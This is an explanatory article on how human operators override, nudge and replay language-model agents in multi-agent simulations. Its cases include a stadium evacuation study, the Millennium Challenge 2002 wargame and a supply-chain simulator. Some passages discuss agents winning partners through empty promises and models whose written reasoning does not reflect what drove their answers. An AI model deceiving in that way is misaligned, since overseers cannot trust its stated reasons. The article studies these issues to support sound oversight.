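# Human override of language-model agents in multi-agent simulations

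## Language-model simulations and what counts as an override

A multi-agent simulation is a computer program in which many decision-makers, called agents, act on a shared world and on each other. Researchers use these simulations to study how individual choices produce prices, alliances or whole fields of science. For decades, researchers wrote each agent's rules by hand. In newer simulations, a large language model (the kind of text-generating system behind chatbots) makes the choices. The program describes an agent's situation in words, and the model writes what the agent plans, says or does.

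People who run these simulations sometimes want to change an agent's decision, to repair an error or to test what the decision caused. In an override, an operator replaces a decision that an agent has made or was about to make. The operator is a person who watches the simulation from outside and can change it. Researchers have published little on overriding agents' offers and replies to each other, and much of the evidence comes from related settings: teams of agents that solve tasks, single agents, and small user studies.

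### How an agent takes a step

A run is one execution of a simulation from a given start. It proceeds in steps, each of which may represent half an hour in a simulated town or a year in a simulated research community. In each step, every agent goes through much the same cycle. Luo and Guan (2026) describe this cycle in *GOD* for a town of language-model agents, whom an operator follows on a map in a web browser.

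The environment is the conventional part of the program, which holds the state of the world and enforces its rules. It first gives the resident an observation: the resident's location, who is nearby, recent messages, the actions available there, and the latest public event. The program adds the resident's profile (identity, routine, relationships, needs, worries, recent history) and any pending instruction from the operator. From this text the agent picks one skill from a fixed catalogue, such as walking somewhere or messaging a neighbour. The environment then applies the choice by computing a path, delivering the message or updating the resident's visible state. Once all the residents have finished, the program writes a frame that records positions, actions, emotions and communications. A message sent in one step appears among a neighbour's recent messages in the next, which is how one agent's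 decision reaches another.

Many systems also give their agents a memory. In *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Liu, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues, 2025), each research agent in a network keeps a private store of its past work, including findings that its peers rejected, and can search it when planning. *Science Utopia?* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates more than 40,000 researchers across 61 separate worlds, and every researcher remembers publications, reviews and funding results from earlier years. Each researcher also has a budget that carries over from year to year, increased by any funding received and reduced by the cost of every action, and a researcher whose budget runs out leaves the field. A poor choice of topic in year two can therefore end a career in year six, partly through the budget and partly through what the researcher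 remembers. An operator who changes one decision should expect it to affect later years in both ways.

A single step can also contain several decisions. Liu and colleagues' agents plan, act by calling a tool or running code, observe the result, and repeat this cycle up to 40 times in one session. An operator could replace the plan, the message or the final action, and an earlier replacement leaves more decisions to the model. A run's trajectory is the ordered record of what the agents saw, said, decided and did, along with the resulting states.

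### A market of six firms

In an invented example, six firms, A to F, trade for ten rounds. In any round, a firm may offer another firm a partnership and answer offers it has received. No firm may have more than two partners at a time.

B enters round 4 with D as a partner, so it has one free place. A and C each offer B a partnership. B refuses A's offer and accepts C's, which fills that place. The operator wants to see what happens if B accepts A's offer.

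### From offer to partnership

A's offer is a proposal, which is an offer by one agent to do something with another on stated terms. The other agent settles it by accepting or refusing. Acceptance creates a collaboration, a standing relation between the two agents that outlasts the messages that began it. A proposal can also end without a reply, and a simulation needs a rule for each of these endings.

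| Status | What brings it about | What holds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Offered | A sends B its terms | B may reply; neither firm has used up a place |
| Accepted | B agrees while the offer is open and both firms have a free place | A collaboration begins and fills one place at each firm |
| Refused | B declines | No collaboration; A may try again if the rules allow it |
| Withdrawn | A takes the offer back before B replies | B can no longer accept |
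| Expired | The deadline passes without a reply | No collaboration, and no decision by B on record |

The last row matters for overrides because an operator who turns a refusal into a partnership replaces B's decision, while one who turns an expired proposal into a partnership supplies a choice B never made. If the program records both refusals and expired proposals as "no deal", the two can't be told apart later.

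This life cycle is much older than language models. Smith (1980) devised it in *The Contract Net Protocol* for networks of processors that share out work. A node with a task to give away, the manager, announces the task with an expiration time. Idle nodes send bids, and the manager awards the contract to the bidder it ranks best. Smith called this "mutual selection" because the contractor chooses which task to bid on and the manager chooses among the bids. A's offer to B has the same structure as the protocol's short form, the directed award. In a directed award, the manager skips the announcement and sends the task to one node, which accepts or refuses, and the refusal message has a slot for the reason.

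In Smith's design, a manager could ask nodes why they had not bid, and the permitted answers were that the node was busy, that it was ineligible, or that it had ranked the task low. Only the last answer reflects a preference. Among the six firms, B's refusal of A also reflected a preference, because B still had a free place when the two offers arrived. If B had been full, the rules would have required the refusal, and overriding it would have broken them. Bids in Smith's design were binding and a node could have several outstanding, so a node could win more work than it could do at once. His test system queued the extra contracts. A market with a hard limit of two partners cannot queue a third, so its program has to check the limit when a firm accepts an offer.

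The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an international association of companies and universities, later turned such exchanges into standards. Its simplest protocol for offers, the Propose protocol (FIPA, 2002), has three messages: propose, accept-proposal and reject-proposal. Unlike a partnership, which commits both sides, the protocol commits only the proposer to act once the other side agrees. Every message in an exchange must carry the same conversation identifier. The standard requires this so that agents can keep track of their dealings, but an operator can use the identifier just as well to match B's refusal to the specific offer A made.

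FIPA also issued its own version of the Contract Net, in which the call for proposals has a deadline. The initiator automatically rejects late proposals, giving lateness as the reason, and a proposal binds its sender as soon as the initiator accepts it. Under a separate procedure for withdrawal, the initiator may ask to cancel an exchange at any point, and the other side replies that the exchange is over or that the cancellation failed. The standard leaves the effects of cancelling an action to the system's builder. If A withdraws its offer in the same round that B accepts it, the builder has to decide which message counts.

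### Offers between language-model agents

When language-model agents negotiate in prose, it can be unclear whether anyone has made an offer. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) uses tags to make this clear. In its free-negotiation markets, five agents on one side (job seekers, in one version) talk with five on the other (companies) until everyone has a match or round 30 ends. A job seeker marks a message APPLY to make a formal application, or TALK to just talk. The company answers an application with ACCEPT or REJECT. One version of the market also has a WITHDRAW tag, which declines the conversation for that round but doesn't take back an offer. With tags like these, an operator can override a specific decision by changing its tag. However, an operator who changes REJECT to ACCEPT without changing the message sends the applicant an acceptance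 worded as a refusal.

Designers of artificial scientists have also built invitations into their systems, though in quite different ways. *Many Heads Are Better Than One* (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2024) starts with a randomly chosen team leader, who invites colleagues one at a time. The program counts how often the leader has co-authored with each scientist, adds one to every count so that strangers have a chance, and converts the counts into probabilities. A colleague with three past collaborations is thus four times as likely to be invited as someone with none. The invited agent reads the leader's profile and the list of current members, writes out its reasoning, and chooses whether to collaborate or refuse. The prompt includes an instruction to feel free to decline.

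Agents sometimes decline invitations to join a team. In an example from Su and colleagues, an agent called Scientist127 accepts an invitation, citing the fit between the two research backgrounds and the leader's 372 papers. Scientist104 refuses the same leader, saying that their interests do not align closely. It also has 408 papers and 11,765 citations to the leader's 4,230 citations, and says it therefore doubts the partnership would improve the work much. The leader keeps inviting agents until the team reaches its planned size. After the team has settled on a topic, the program prompts each member to say whether the topic interests them, and those who say no may leave. An operator who overrides an agent's decision about joining therefore has not ensured that the agent will stay.

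In Liu and colleagues' system, a research agent instead searches a registry of its colleagues' expertise and publication records, then calls a tool named EstablishCollaboration with the chosen colleague's identifier. The tool opens a message channel, and the calling agent remains the lead investigator. Liu and colleagues describe no step at which the chosen colleague can refuse, so an operator could block the call or add a link but would have no reply to reverse. Jin and colleagues use no invitations at all. Each researcher in their system scores possible co-authors by a weighted sum of signals such as topical similarity and overlap in recent publications. An operator can therefore override a refusal only if the designer has let agents refuse. The two invitation systems are also task-solving teams, built to produce good research ideas. They show how a designer can arrange offers and replies,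 but not how overriding a reply would change a simulated market.

### Changing a run, and running it again

An intervention is any change an operator makes to a run in progress. Asking an agent a question is not necessarily an intervention. Luo and Guan's control room has one command for questions, which leaves the environment unchanged, and a separate command for interventions.

The mildest interventions are nudges, which change what agents observe but leave the decision to them. Telling B, before it replies, that A has won a large order would be a nudge. So would announcing to a simulated town that a nearby volcano has erupted, an example from Luo and Guan. An override is the strongest kind of intervention because it takes the decision away from the agent. Some commands in the same control room come close to this. For example, an order to gather at a named place goes straight to the program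 that computes routes, without waiting for the residents to choose. The simulated world's rules can still block an override. In tests, the program recorded the commanded destination for 78 of 84 targeted agents, and all six failures came from one scenario in which the route-finder reported the destination, a gymnasium, as unreachable.

To change something that has already happened, the operator needs a checkpoint, a saved copy of the state of the agents and the world from which a run can continue. Suppose the program saved one in round 4, after A and C had made their offers and before B answered. A reset returns the run to that checkpoint. A branch starts a new continuation from the checkpoint and keeps the earlier one, so the operator has both the history in which B joined C and the one in which B joins A.

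Playback shows a stored trajectory again without calling the models, so B refuses A in round 4 every time the operator watches it. A replay runs the agents again from a checkpoint, with or without a change. The models produce new text, and B might accept A even if the operator changed nothing, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently on different occasions. Usage varies between authors. Luo and Guan use "browser replay" for a static record of finished frames, and viewing that record is playback in the sense used here.

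If the operator overrides B's refusal and the market then develops differently, some of the difference may come from running the models again. To account for this, the operator can compare the result with a placebo replay, which resets to the checkpoint, reinserts B's original refusal of A and acceptance of C unchanged, and runs the remaining rounds. The change log records every intervention, with its author, its reason and its place in the trajectory. Luo and Guan store the target, wording, result, simulated time and step of each command, which covers the place but not the reason.

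### Three things that resemble an override

Changing the settings before a run is the most common of them. Jin and colleagues built ten matched sets of worlds that differ only in their mix of researchers: mostly bold explorers, mostly cautious explorers who move to nearby topics, or mostly researchers who stay with familiar topics. Research was spread more evenly over topics in the worlds with mostly cautious explorers than in those where most researchers stayed with familiar topics, by 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a finding about populations, because the mix affected every decision from the first year on. The equivalent for the six firms would be to write a preference for A into B's profile before round 1. B might then accept A in round 4, but it might also have turned D away in round 2, and the operator would then be observing a different market. An override in round 4 would leave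 the first three rounds unchanged. Jin and colleagues also use "intervention" for a penalty they can build into the funding rules, but that is a setting, not an override.

A person can also play a character inside the simulation. Someone who takes over firm B reads B's observations, writes B's messages and works within B's limits, while the other firms respond as they would to any partner. An operator, by contrast, works from outside the simulation, can see all six firms, and replaces a choice that B's model made or was about to make. If a person plays B from the start, the model makes no choice for a placebo replay to restore. The two roles can overlap, since an operator who dictates B's replies in every round from 4 to 10 has in effect become a player.

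The third is approval of an agent's action in the real world, as when a coding assistant asks its user before deleting files. A wrong answer from the user can destroy real files, whereas B's acceptance of A changes only the simulated market, and the operator can return to the checkpoint and try the other reply. Studies of approval can help a designer judge how well people read an agent's plans under time pressure, but not how five other firms react when B changes its answer.

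## Deciding what an override is for

An operator who changes firm B's refusal of A into an acceptance might be correcting a fault, running an experiment, passing on information or trying to get A a partner. The entry in the trajectory looks the same in all four cases, but the conclusions a reader can draw from the rest of the run depend on the purpose. Operators should therefore decide on the purpose before they intervene and record it in the change log as the reason for the override.

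Whatever the purpose, the operator has to change both of B's replies. B had room for only one more partner, so an operator who makes B accept A must also make B refuse C.

### Four purposes

A repair fixes a run that has broken the simulation's own rules. Suppose A offered B 50% of the profits, but the program dropped a digit, so B read 5% and refused. The best repair is to correct the text and let B answer again, since writing in an acceptance would assume that the low share was B's only objection. The repaired run is still evidence about what the simulation was built to study, as long as the operator corrects the same fault wherever it occurs. In the original example, though, nothing was broken, and B preferred C. If an operator overrides that choice because it seems foolish, the override is not a repair, and the run no longer shows what these agents do when left alone.

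In a what-if, the operator accepts that B's refusal was valid and replaces it to find out what depended on it. The altered run is evidence about consequences inside the simulated market, such as whether A does better with a partner or whether C finds another one. It isn't evidence about how B chooses or how likely B was to accept A, because the operator made the choice. The operator still needs to check any claim about consequences against a placebo replay. Finding out whether real firms would react the same way requires evidence from real firms.

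Operators also know things that the agents don't. An operator who knows that C will run out of materials in round 6 might nudge B by telling it so and letting it decide, or might write in the acceptance, reasoning that a well-informed B would have picked A. Only the nudge produces evidence about how B uses the information, because the override assumes the answer. Either way, the run now describes a market in which one firm knew more than the others, and it matters where the knowledge came from. If any real firm could have looked up C's stocks, the operator has filled a gap in the simulation. But if the operator learned of the shortage by watching an earlier run to the end, the operator has given B hindsight, and the run can't show how firms choose partners under uncertainty.

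Sometimes the operator wants a particular result, which can be reasonable. Someone testing a display of partnerships needs partnerships to display, and a class studying alliances needs an alliance. But if the operator makes B accept A so that A will survive to round 10, A's survival isn't evidence of whether such firms usually survive. The run can show that the result was possible under the rules, and how much help it took. A result that took one override in round 4 is a different finding from one that took nine. Some other findings, such as whether the display kept up with the market, may not depend on the winner.

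### Emergency planners and a simulated stadium

There is little evidence on how operators work with these purposes, and the most useful study concerns crowds rather than offers and replies. In *WhatIf*, Li, Shirado and colleagues (2026) simulated a university's outdoor graduation ceremony and gave the simulation to five of the university's emergency preparedness professionals. The design drew on 16 months of work with the same team, including interviews with three of the five.

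The crowd had 12,278 agents, each with a persona, and many belonged to families or other groups. A language model decided where an agent wanted to go, gave a reason, and wrote any message to the agent's group. Conventional code moved the agents, spread the fires and slowed people down where the crowd was dense. The program called the model only when an agent's situation changed, for example because of a new announcement or a nearby threat. This kept the simulation fast enough to use in a meeting, and most rounds took a second or two.

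The planners could edit announcements, add exits and obstacles, introduce threats, and place police officers or coordinators (staff who direct people to an exit). Most of these changes altered the agents' situation but let them choose where to go, so they were interventions but not overrides. The planners could also move agents by hand, which comes closer to an override.

Each of the five planners first followed a researcher through a 30-minute tornado exercise, then had 45 minutes alone to work out a response to an active shooter. Three of them later compared their results and worked on a shared run. In the individual sessions, the planners created 14 simulations, made 259 interventions and ran 593 rounds. That is about 18 interventions per simulation, or one every two to three rounds. When planners intervene this often, they can learn how their changes turned out together but can't tell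 which ones saved lives.

Li and colleagues describe a recurring cycle of intervening, simulating, inspecting and forking, which is their word for starting a branch. A planner made a burst of changes and ran the simulation to see what the crowd did. The planner then stopped to find out why, by reading agents' stated reasons, going back along the timeline, or interviewing agents, who answered in character. Three times, a planner who had found an explanation forked the simulation from an earlier moment and tried a revised plan, so that the old and new versions shared the same past.

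One planner went through the full cycle, another spent a long time inspecting repeated runs before forking late, and a third branched twice from the same base run. Without inspection, the cycle would be trial and error, because a planner would see that fewer agents had died but not whether the reason would hold in a real stadium. Inspection is also easy to skip. The logs of the individual sessions contain only 32 inspections of agents and 3 interviews, and one planner said that with so many features, they sometimes forgot to inspect.

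### When the agents do something unexpected

Some of the most useful moments came when the agents did not do what a planner expected. One planner watched agents ignore his announcement and keep heading for an exit near a fire. He was frustrated at first, then recognised his own expectation as a bias in his planning. He pointed out that planners would not need a simulation if they already knew where people would go. If he had overridden those agents and sent them to a safer exit, the evacuation would have looked better, but he would have missed the problem with his plan.

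Another planner noticed agents with accessibility needs crossing the whole stadium during a shooting because there was only one accessible exit. The team had not raised this in its earlier tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an emergency around a map. The discussion moved from evacuation routes to the building itself. The shooter scenario also led the planners to debate whether to send any announcement at all during an attack.

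But not every surprise pointed to a gap in the plan. In the shooter scenario, agents gathered in orderly formations when they should have scattered. The planner who had spotted the accessibility problem thought this looked wrong and interviewed some of the agents. She found that they were trying to agree within their groups before moving, which people under fire are unlikely to do.

To tell a planning blind spot from an implausible agent, the planners had to trace the behaviour to its cause and check whether that cause exists outside the simulation. The long walk to the ramp came from the stadium's layout, which the team could go and check. The program produced the orderly crowds by letting group members discuss a destination for up to three rounds before imposing one. Interviewing the agents would not have been enough to identify these causes, because a language model can give a plausible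 reason that played no part in the agent's decision, although in this case the agents' answers matched how the program worked.

Other cases are harder to settle. Some agents ran towards the shooter, and one told a planner in an interview that it was trying to find a friend. She said she could understand this, though she would not do the same. The motive is believable, but she could not check it against a map or a line of code. To judge it, the team would need evidence of what people do in real shootings. Another planner found the agents' interview answers too similar, and doubted that the 12,000 agents represented 12,000 different reactions.

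The cause also determines what to change. In the case of the accessible exit, the planners should change the plan and leave the agents alone. In the case of the orderly crowds, someone should change the discussion procedure for all agents under threat rather than pull groups apart by hand. The planner would then be adding knowledge about panic that the simulation lacked, not making a repair in the sense used above, because the run had followed its rules. The simulated stadium also lacked underground tunnels and entrances that might serve as emergency exits, both of which the planners knew about.

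The three planners' shared run lasted 185 rounds, the longest in the study, and had the fewest deaths. This is weak evidence that their plan was better, since they had already practised on the scenario and kept adjusting the run. Li and colleagues warn against reading the system's outputs as calibrated forecasts. The study had no comparison group, such as planners using only a tabletop exercise. All five participants came from one organisation, and their usability scores averaged 70.7, ranging from 46.7 to 86.7. The study shows that experts can find good questions by intervening in a run, but not that their plans improve as a result.

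The planners mostly changed things that a real team controls, such as the position of officers or the wording of an announcement. If they had overridden every agent who ran towards the shooter, deaths might have fallen further, but no real team could do that. Similarly, a regulator might be able to publish firm A's accounts but probably couldn't dictate firm B's reply, so an operator who wants to advise a regulator should change what B can read.

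### Millennium Challenge 2002

The danger of pushing a simulation towards a wanted result is easiest to see in a wargame played by people. In July and August 2002, U.S. Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge 2002, which combined computer simulations with live manoeuvres and involved more than 13,500 participants. The command wanted to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept for winning wars much faster. In the scenario, set in 2007, Blue, the US side, faced Red, the forces of a rogue commander in an invented Middle Eastern country.

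Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red. *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, by the journalist Jones, reports that General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, said publicly before the game that it was "free play" and that Van Riper had the opportunity to win. Red struck first, with missiles from commercial ships and with aircraft that kept radio silence. Within ten minutes, it had sunk nineteen Blue ships, including the aircraft carrier. The controllers then "refloated" all but four of them and continued the game.

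Van Riper set out his complaint in a classified report that August. The Pentagon released part of it in 2024, eleven years after Jones requested it (National Security Archive, 2024). In *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, Van Riper (2002) wrote that the controllers had set the number of losses by working backwards from the fewest ships Blue needed to carry on. The four ships they counted as destroyed included no major warships or amphibious ships.

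He objected even more strongly to what followed. From 29 July, the exercise director bypassed him and sent orders to Red's forces. One message set out a plan for Red's air-defence units to switch on their radars and absorb Blue's strikes, with the controllers turning the defences off if the strikes didn't work. Later, Blue could not gather enough force to attack four disputed islands, so the controllers had Red's troops on two of them surrender. When Blue could not find Red's commander, the controllers scripted his location each day until a planned raid killed him on 9 August. Van Riper concluded that the result was "preordained" and that the military could credibly present the event only as a training exercise.

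The organisers answered him at a press briefing in September. Kernan and Cash (2002), in *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, stressed that this was an experiment with real troops and a fixed timetable, with certain transport aircraft available for only 36 hours. Micah Zenko, who has written a book on red teams, likewise told Jones that the organisers would refloat the fleet if they had to do so to run such a large event. The live exercises could not have gone ahead realistically without the fleet.

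Kernan also argued that faults in the simulation had helped Red's attack. The real ships had to train in lanes close to shore, and the program moved the simulated ships to the same positions, although the Navy would normally have fought from beyond the horizon. The organisers had also switched off the simulated ships' self-defence systems because the systems were attacking civilian traffic. Kernan denied that anyone had decided the outcome in advance. He said that only two of the experiment's four main concepts were ready to go forward, which is some evidence that his command had not simply approved everything. Major General Dean Cash, who directed the experiments, said they had learned from the loss that Blue's staff, using a new intelligence tool, had failed to foresee the attack even though their commander had sensed it was coming.

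This defence works better for the refloating than for the later scripting. If the ships were in the wrong place with their defences off, correcting the result would have been a repair, but the proper way to do it was to recalculate the attack with the faults removed. A retired naval officer who assessed the losses did this for one fault, which had stopped Blue's missiles from shooting down air-launched missiles, and the correction saved one cruiser. By Van Riper's account, the controllers chose their own figure to keep the event going. That was a legitimate practical aim, but a figure chosen for that reason was useless as an estimate of what the attack would have done.

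The timetable likewise explains why the landings had to take place on certain days, but a scripted surrender is still not evidence that Blue's concept worked. The organisers also gave no single consistent reason for their interventions. When Van Riper wanted to use chemical weapons, the exercise director told him this did not fit his character. Three days later, the controllers refused another request because Blue's response would have required a higher level of secrecy. At the September briefing, Kernan cited the limited time with the aircraft. All three reasons may have been true, but a reader can't tell which one was decisive.

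Some findings are still valid despite all this. Kernan reported that Blue's commander, aboard a transport aircraft, had stayed in contact with more than 400 planners and commanders, a result that did not depend on who won. The staff's failure to foresee the attack is also useful evidence, since it happened before the controllers restored the fleet. But Blue's eventual victory can't show that rapid decisive operations would defeat an opponent who was free to adapt. In its final report, U.S. Joint Forces Command nevertheless called the event the "most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date".

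In a comment on the dispute that autumn, the U.S. Naval Institute (2002) recalled a precedent from a Japanese wargame held before the Battle of Midway. Several Japanese carriers were sunk in the game, but the umpires cancelled the sinkings to avoid offending their superiors, and Japan went on to lose carriers in the battle.

### A test before intervening

Before changing an agent's decision, an operator can ask whether they would make the same change if the decision had favoured the result they hope for.

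An operator who hopes agent A will prosper may find that agent B refused A's offer because the program garbled it. Overriding the refusal is a repair if the operator would also have corrected the error had it made A's offer look better than it was and led B to accept. Otherwise, the purpose of the override is to help A, and the operator should record that purpose.

Van Riper's evidence suggests that the controllers of Millennium Challenge would have struggled to pass this test. They intervened when Red's attack sank Blue's fleet, but Blue also benefited from unrealistic assumptions. Blue fired 67 more missile interceptors than would have existed even if the first 50 had arrived a year early. Van Riper warned against drawing any conclusions from Blue's success in missile defence.

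The test changes slightly for the other purposes. For a what-if, the operator should be as willing to turn an acceptance of A into a refusal as the reverse, and ideally should try both. When adding knowledge, the operator should ask whether they would have told B the same fact if it had counted against A. An operator who is openly pushing for a result will answer no. This does no harm if the change log records the purpose and nobody later presents the result as the agents' own.

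The question is hard to answer honestly halfway through a run that is going badly. It is safer to write the rule before the run starts, for example "if the program garbles an offer, correct it and ask the firm again". The program can then look for every such case, including those in which the correction makes A lose a partner.

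## Showing plans, proposals and replies to a person

To find out whether the program garbled A's offer, an operator has to compare what A sent with what B read. In an ordinary log, messages from four other firms can separate the two. A display made for overrides puts everything relevant to a decision in one place, so the operator can judge the decision before changing it.

### What to show for one decision

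The table fills in such a display for B's refusal of A in round 4, with invented terms and messages.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposal | Number 17, round 4: A offers B a partnership |
| Terms the program enforces | Equal shares of the joint profit until round 10 |
| A's message | "We will always serve you first." |
| B's reply | Refused, while the offer was still open |
| Limits at that moment | B had one partner (D) and one free place; A had two free places |
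| B's plan | Find a partner that delivers reliably |
| B's stated reason | "C delivers on time more often than A." |
| What B read | C's offer, then A's offer; both firms' delivery records for rounds 1 to 3 |
| What B could not see | C's stock of materials; A's private plan |
| Decisions that depend on this one | B accepted C in the same round, which filled B's last place |

"What B read" should contain the exact text the program gave the model. If A offered 50% of the profits and B read 5%, the operator can see the error only there. "What B could not see" keeps the operator from judging B by facts it didn't have at the time, such as C's coming shortage of materials.

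A proposal's terms and its message need separate fields because the message can contain promises that no rule enforces. For example, agent A can promise to serve agent B first, then break that promise without penalty if the program never checks it.

The last field lists B's acceptance of C, which has to change along with the refusal. A program can find such links from the rules of the market, but it can't determine whom A would approach next, or what C would do without B, until the run continues.

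### Supply-chain partners in SCSimulator

The closest existing system to the six-firm market is SCSimulator, which Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built with three industry managers and two academic researchers. Its agents are firms looking for suppliers and customers, and any firm can turn another down. The test data cover 35 anonymised firms in and around the paper-packaging industry over eight quarters.

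In each turn, a firm's model writes a list of plans, such as gaining customers in a new sector, with a reason for each. It then turns each plan into search criteria (industries, desired features and their weights), and the program returns a ranked list of candidates. The model picks candidates from the list and writes a request to each, or ends existing partnerships if the plan is to cut back. Finally, each firm that received requests accepts or declines them one by one, giving reasons.

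The user works with five linked screens:

- The Control Panel holds the settings, including the language model, the number of turns, and "Knowledge", the text that tells all firms or one firm what to consider.
- The Global View maps every firm at each point in time and connects a selected firm to its partners.
- The Focus View follows one firm, with its suppliers on the left and its customers on the right, drawn as berries on bushes.
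- The Adjustment View lists a firm's Knowledge, the requests it sent and the requests it received.
- The Simulation Path View draws the turns as a tree, so that users can switch between alternative continuations.

The Adjustment View includes much of what the table above lists. A user can open a plan to see the reason for it and its candidates, including those the firm passed over, and can open a candidate to read the dialogue and the reply. Gao and colleagues don't describe a field for the other decisions that depend on a reply.

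Users can also intervene from this screen. They can rewrite a firm's Knowledge, which leaves the choice of partners to the model. They can also edit plans and candidates directly, using buttons to negate a rejected collaboration, add an entry or delete one. A reset button discards the edits, and an apply button confirms them and records them in the tree.

### Reasons beside scores

The experts who helped design SCSimulator found the agents' written reasons insufficient because the text didn't show how much each side gained or lost from a partnership. Gao and colleagues therefore added a second kind of explanation, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) scores, which divide a prediction among the inputs that produced it.

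An input's score is the change it makes to the prediction, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be added. Suppose a model predicts a firm's performance as 40 with no inputs. The prediction is 50 given only that D is a partner, 46 given only the firm's technology rating, and 60 given both. Adding D first raises the prediction by 10, and adding D second raises it by 14, so D's score is 12. The technology rating scores 8 by the same method, and the two scores add up to the full rise of 20.

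In SCSimulator, a conventional statistical model predicts a firm's performance from its features and direct connections. Performance measures include the firm's number of partners and PageRank, which rates how central a firm is in the network. The scores therefore explain the predicted performance, not why a firm's language model chose or refused a partner.

A scenario adapted from the sessions of two study participants shows how the two explanations can disagree. The user told a long-established firm, 4838, to pursue customers in new sectors and drop outdated partners. The firm dropped partner 8605, citing 8605's low operations rating, although the SHAP scores indicated that 8605 was helping 4838's performance. 4838 then won no new customers. One target, 8752, declined because 4838's technology rating was well below that of its current suppliers. After reading these replies, the user wrote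 a more cautious strategy and reran the simulation, and 4838 gained two customers in the specialty food sector.

Showing the reason beside the score helped the user see that agent 4838 was following its instructions at the expense of its performance. One participant in the study also treated agreement between the reason and the score as a check on the agent's reasoning. But if a firm says it chose a partner for its technology, and technology scores highly, that only makes the reason sensible according to the forecast. The firm's model might still have chosen that partner because it came first in the list.

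### How much freedom the firms should have

Gao and colleagues tested SCSimulator with 12 people, mostly students but including a professor of management and two company managers. Half took the role of an industry analyst and half that of a manager at 4838. Each had a 15-minute introduction and then worked for 80 minutes while thinking aloud.

The analysts rated the Adjustment View 4.5 out of 5 on average for showing the agents' decisions and allowing edits, and the managers rated it 4.17. Both groups doubted that most people would learn the system quickly, with averages of 1.67 and 1.33. The study had no comparison system and didn't test whether participants understood the agents' decisions.

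The participants disagreed about how freely the firms should act. Four valued agents that went beyond their instructions, for instance by ignoring Knowledge that didn't suit the situation. One said that simulation is "meaningful precisely under uncertainty". Three others worried that firms would exploit gaps in the rules by making promises they could not keep, and one of them objected that "cost-free deception" would make the simulation unrealistic.

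These positions conflict less than they seem to. A firm is free to ignore bad advice, but one that wins a partner with an empty promise is exploiting a flaw in the simulation, because a real firm would usually face consequences for breaking its word. The designer can fix this by making promises binding or penalizing broken ones, and still let the models choose their partners. Until then, an operator who sees enforced terms and free text in separate fields can at least tell which acceptances relied on an empty promise.

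### Plans as graphs in AMBIPOM

SCSimulator shows plans as expandable lists. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes AMBIPOM, a prototype that draws a plan as a graph. AMBIPOM is built to solve tasks, so its agents don't bargain with or refuse each other. A planning model divides a question among four specialised agents, for code, mathematics, web search and common sense. Each subtask appears as a card with its agent, instructions, inputs, outputs, status and execution log, and an arrow joins two cards when one needs the other's output.

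One test question asked for the distance between the birthplaces of two basketball players who had won the same award in different years. The plan needs steps to identify the players, look up their birthplaces, find the coordinates and compute the distance. If the search agent names the wrong player, the user can follow the arrows to every later result the mistake affects.

A user who wants to change the plan has three choices to make:

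- **Text or direct editing.** The user can describe the change in words and let the planning model carry it out, or edit the graph by hand, in which case the program makes exactly that edit.
- **Whole plan or part.** A written instruction can apply to the entire plan or only to the subtasks the user has selected.
- **Small or large edits.** A small edit adds, deletes or changes a single subtask or arrow. A large one merges several subtasks or splits one into several, and the model can work out the details.

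He and colleagues compared AMBIPOM with a basic version that offered only whole-plan instructions and small manual edits. Thirteen people from one industrial research lab used both versions, repairing faulty plans for four questions with each.

| Average result | Basic version | AMBIPOM |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Completeness of the plan, out of 3 | 2.90 | 2.81 |
| Minutes per task | 8.16 | 8.26 |
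| Editing operations | 29.8 | 45.4 |
| Mental effort of direct editing, out of 7 | 4.39 | 3.92 |

The extra tools made editing feel easier but didn't improve the results. Participants completed 33 of 52 tasks correctly with the tools and 37 of 52 without them, a difference too small to show that the tools did harm. Overall, five participants preferred model-assisted merging and splitting, four preferred giving instructions for a selected part, four preferred giving instructions for the whole plan, and nobody preferred manual editing. They mixed the methods, often describing a broad change in words and then fixing details by hand. One participant compared rewriting a whole plan to "rolling a dice".

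The researchers also noticed that participants checked intermediate results carefully at first but later, as they tired, accepted answers that looked plausible. They did not measure how often this happened, but it matters for anyone who has to watch a long run. He and colleagues recommend previewing the effects of an edit and warning automatically about broken connections. In the six-firm market, the equivalent is a warning that making B accept A would give B three partners.

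A separate test with 1,150 deliberately damaged plans showed that editing one part of a plan without seeing the rest can reduce accuracy. On the arithmetic plans, the planning model reached the right answer 84% of the time when it rewrote the whole plan. When it saw and rewrote only the selected part, its accuracy fell to 54.5%, even excluding revisions that the program couldn't fit back into the plan. Showing it the full plan while it revised the part raised this to 65.7%. An operator who sees B's refusal of A but not its acceptance of C is in a similar position to the model that saw only the selected part.

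### Whether the stated reason moved the decision

Both displays rely partly on explanations that a language model wrote. Such an explanation is faithful if it reports what influenced the decision. *What People Almost Did* (2026), a paper on simulated people, treats an agent's reasoning as a hypothesis about the process behind its action. Operators would do well to treat B's reason the same way. Asking B about it afterwards, as Luo and Guan's control room allows, only produces another model-written explanation.

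Sometimes the order of a model's answer is a reason to doubt its explanation. Language models write from beginning to end, and SCSimulator's published request format has the model write whether it chose a candidate before it writes why, so the written reason can't have produced the choice. Asking for the reason first is better but guarantees little, since earlier work cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that models often keep writing out their reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

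Most measurements of faithfulness come from single models answering exam questions. Researchers add a hint to the question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer A, and look for cases in which the hint changes the model's answer. The reasoning is faithful if it acknowledges the hint. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 openly available models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The type of hint with the lowest rate, 35.5%, drew models towards consistency with an earlier answer. An agent with a memory of its past decisions may be under similar pressure.

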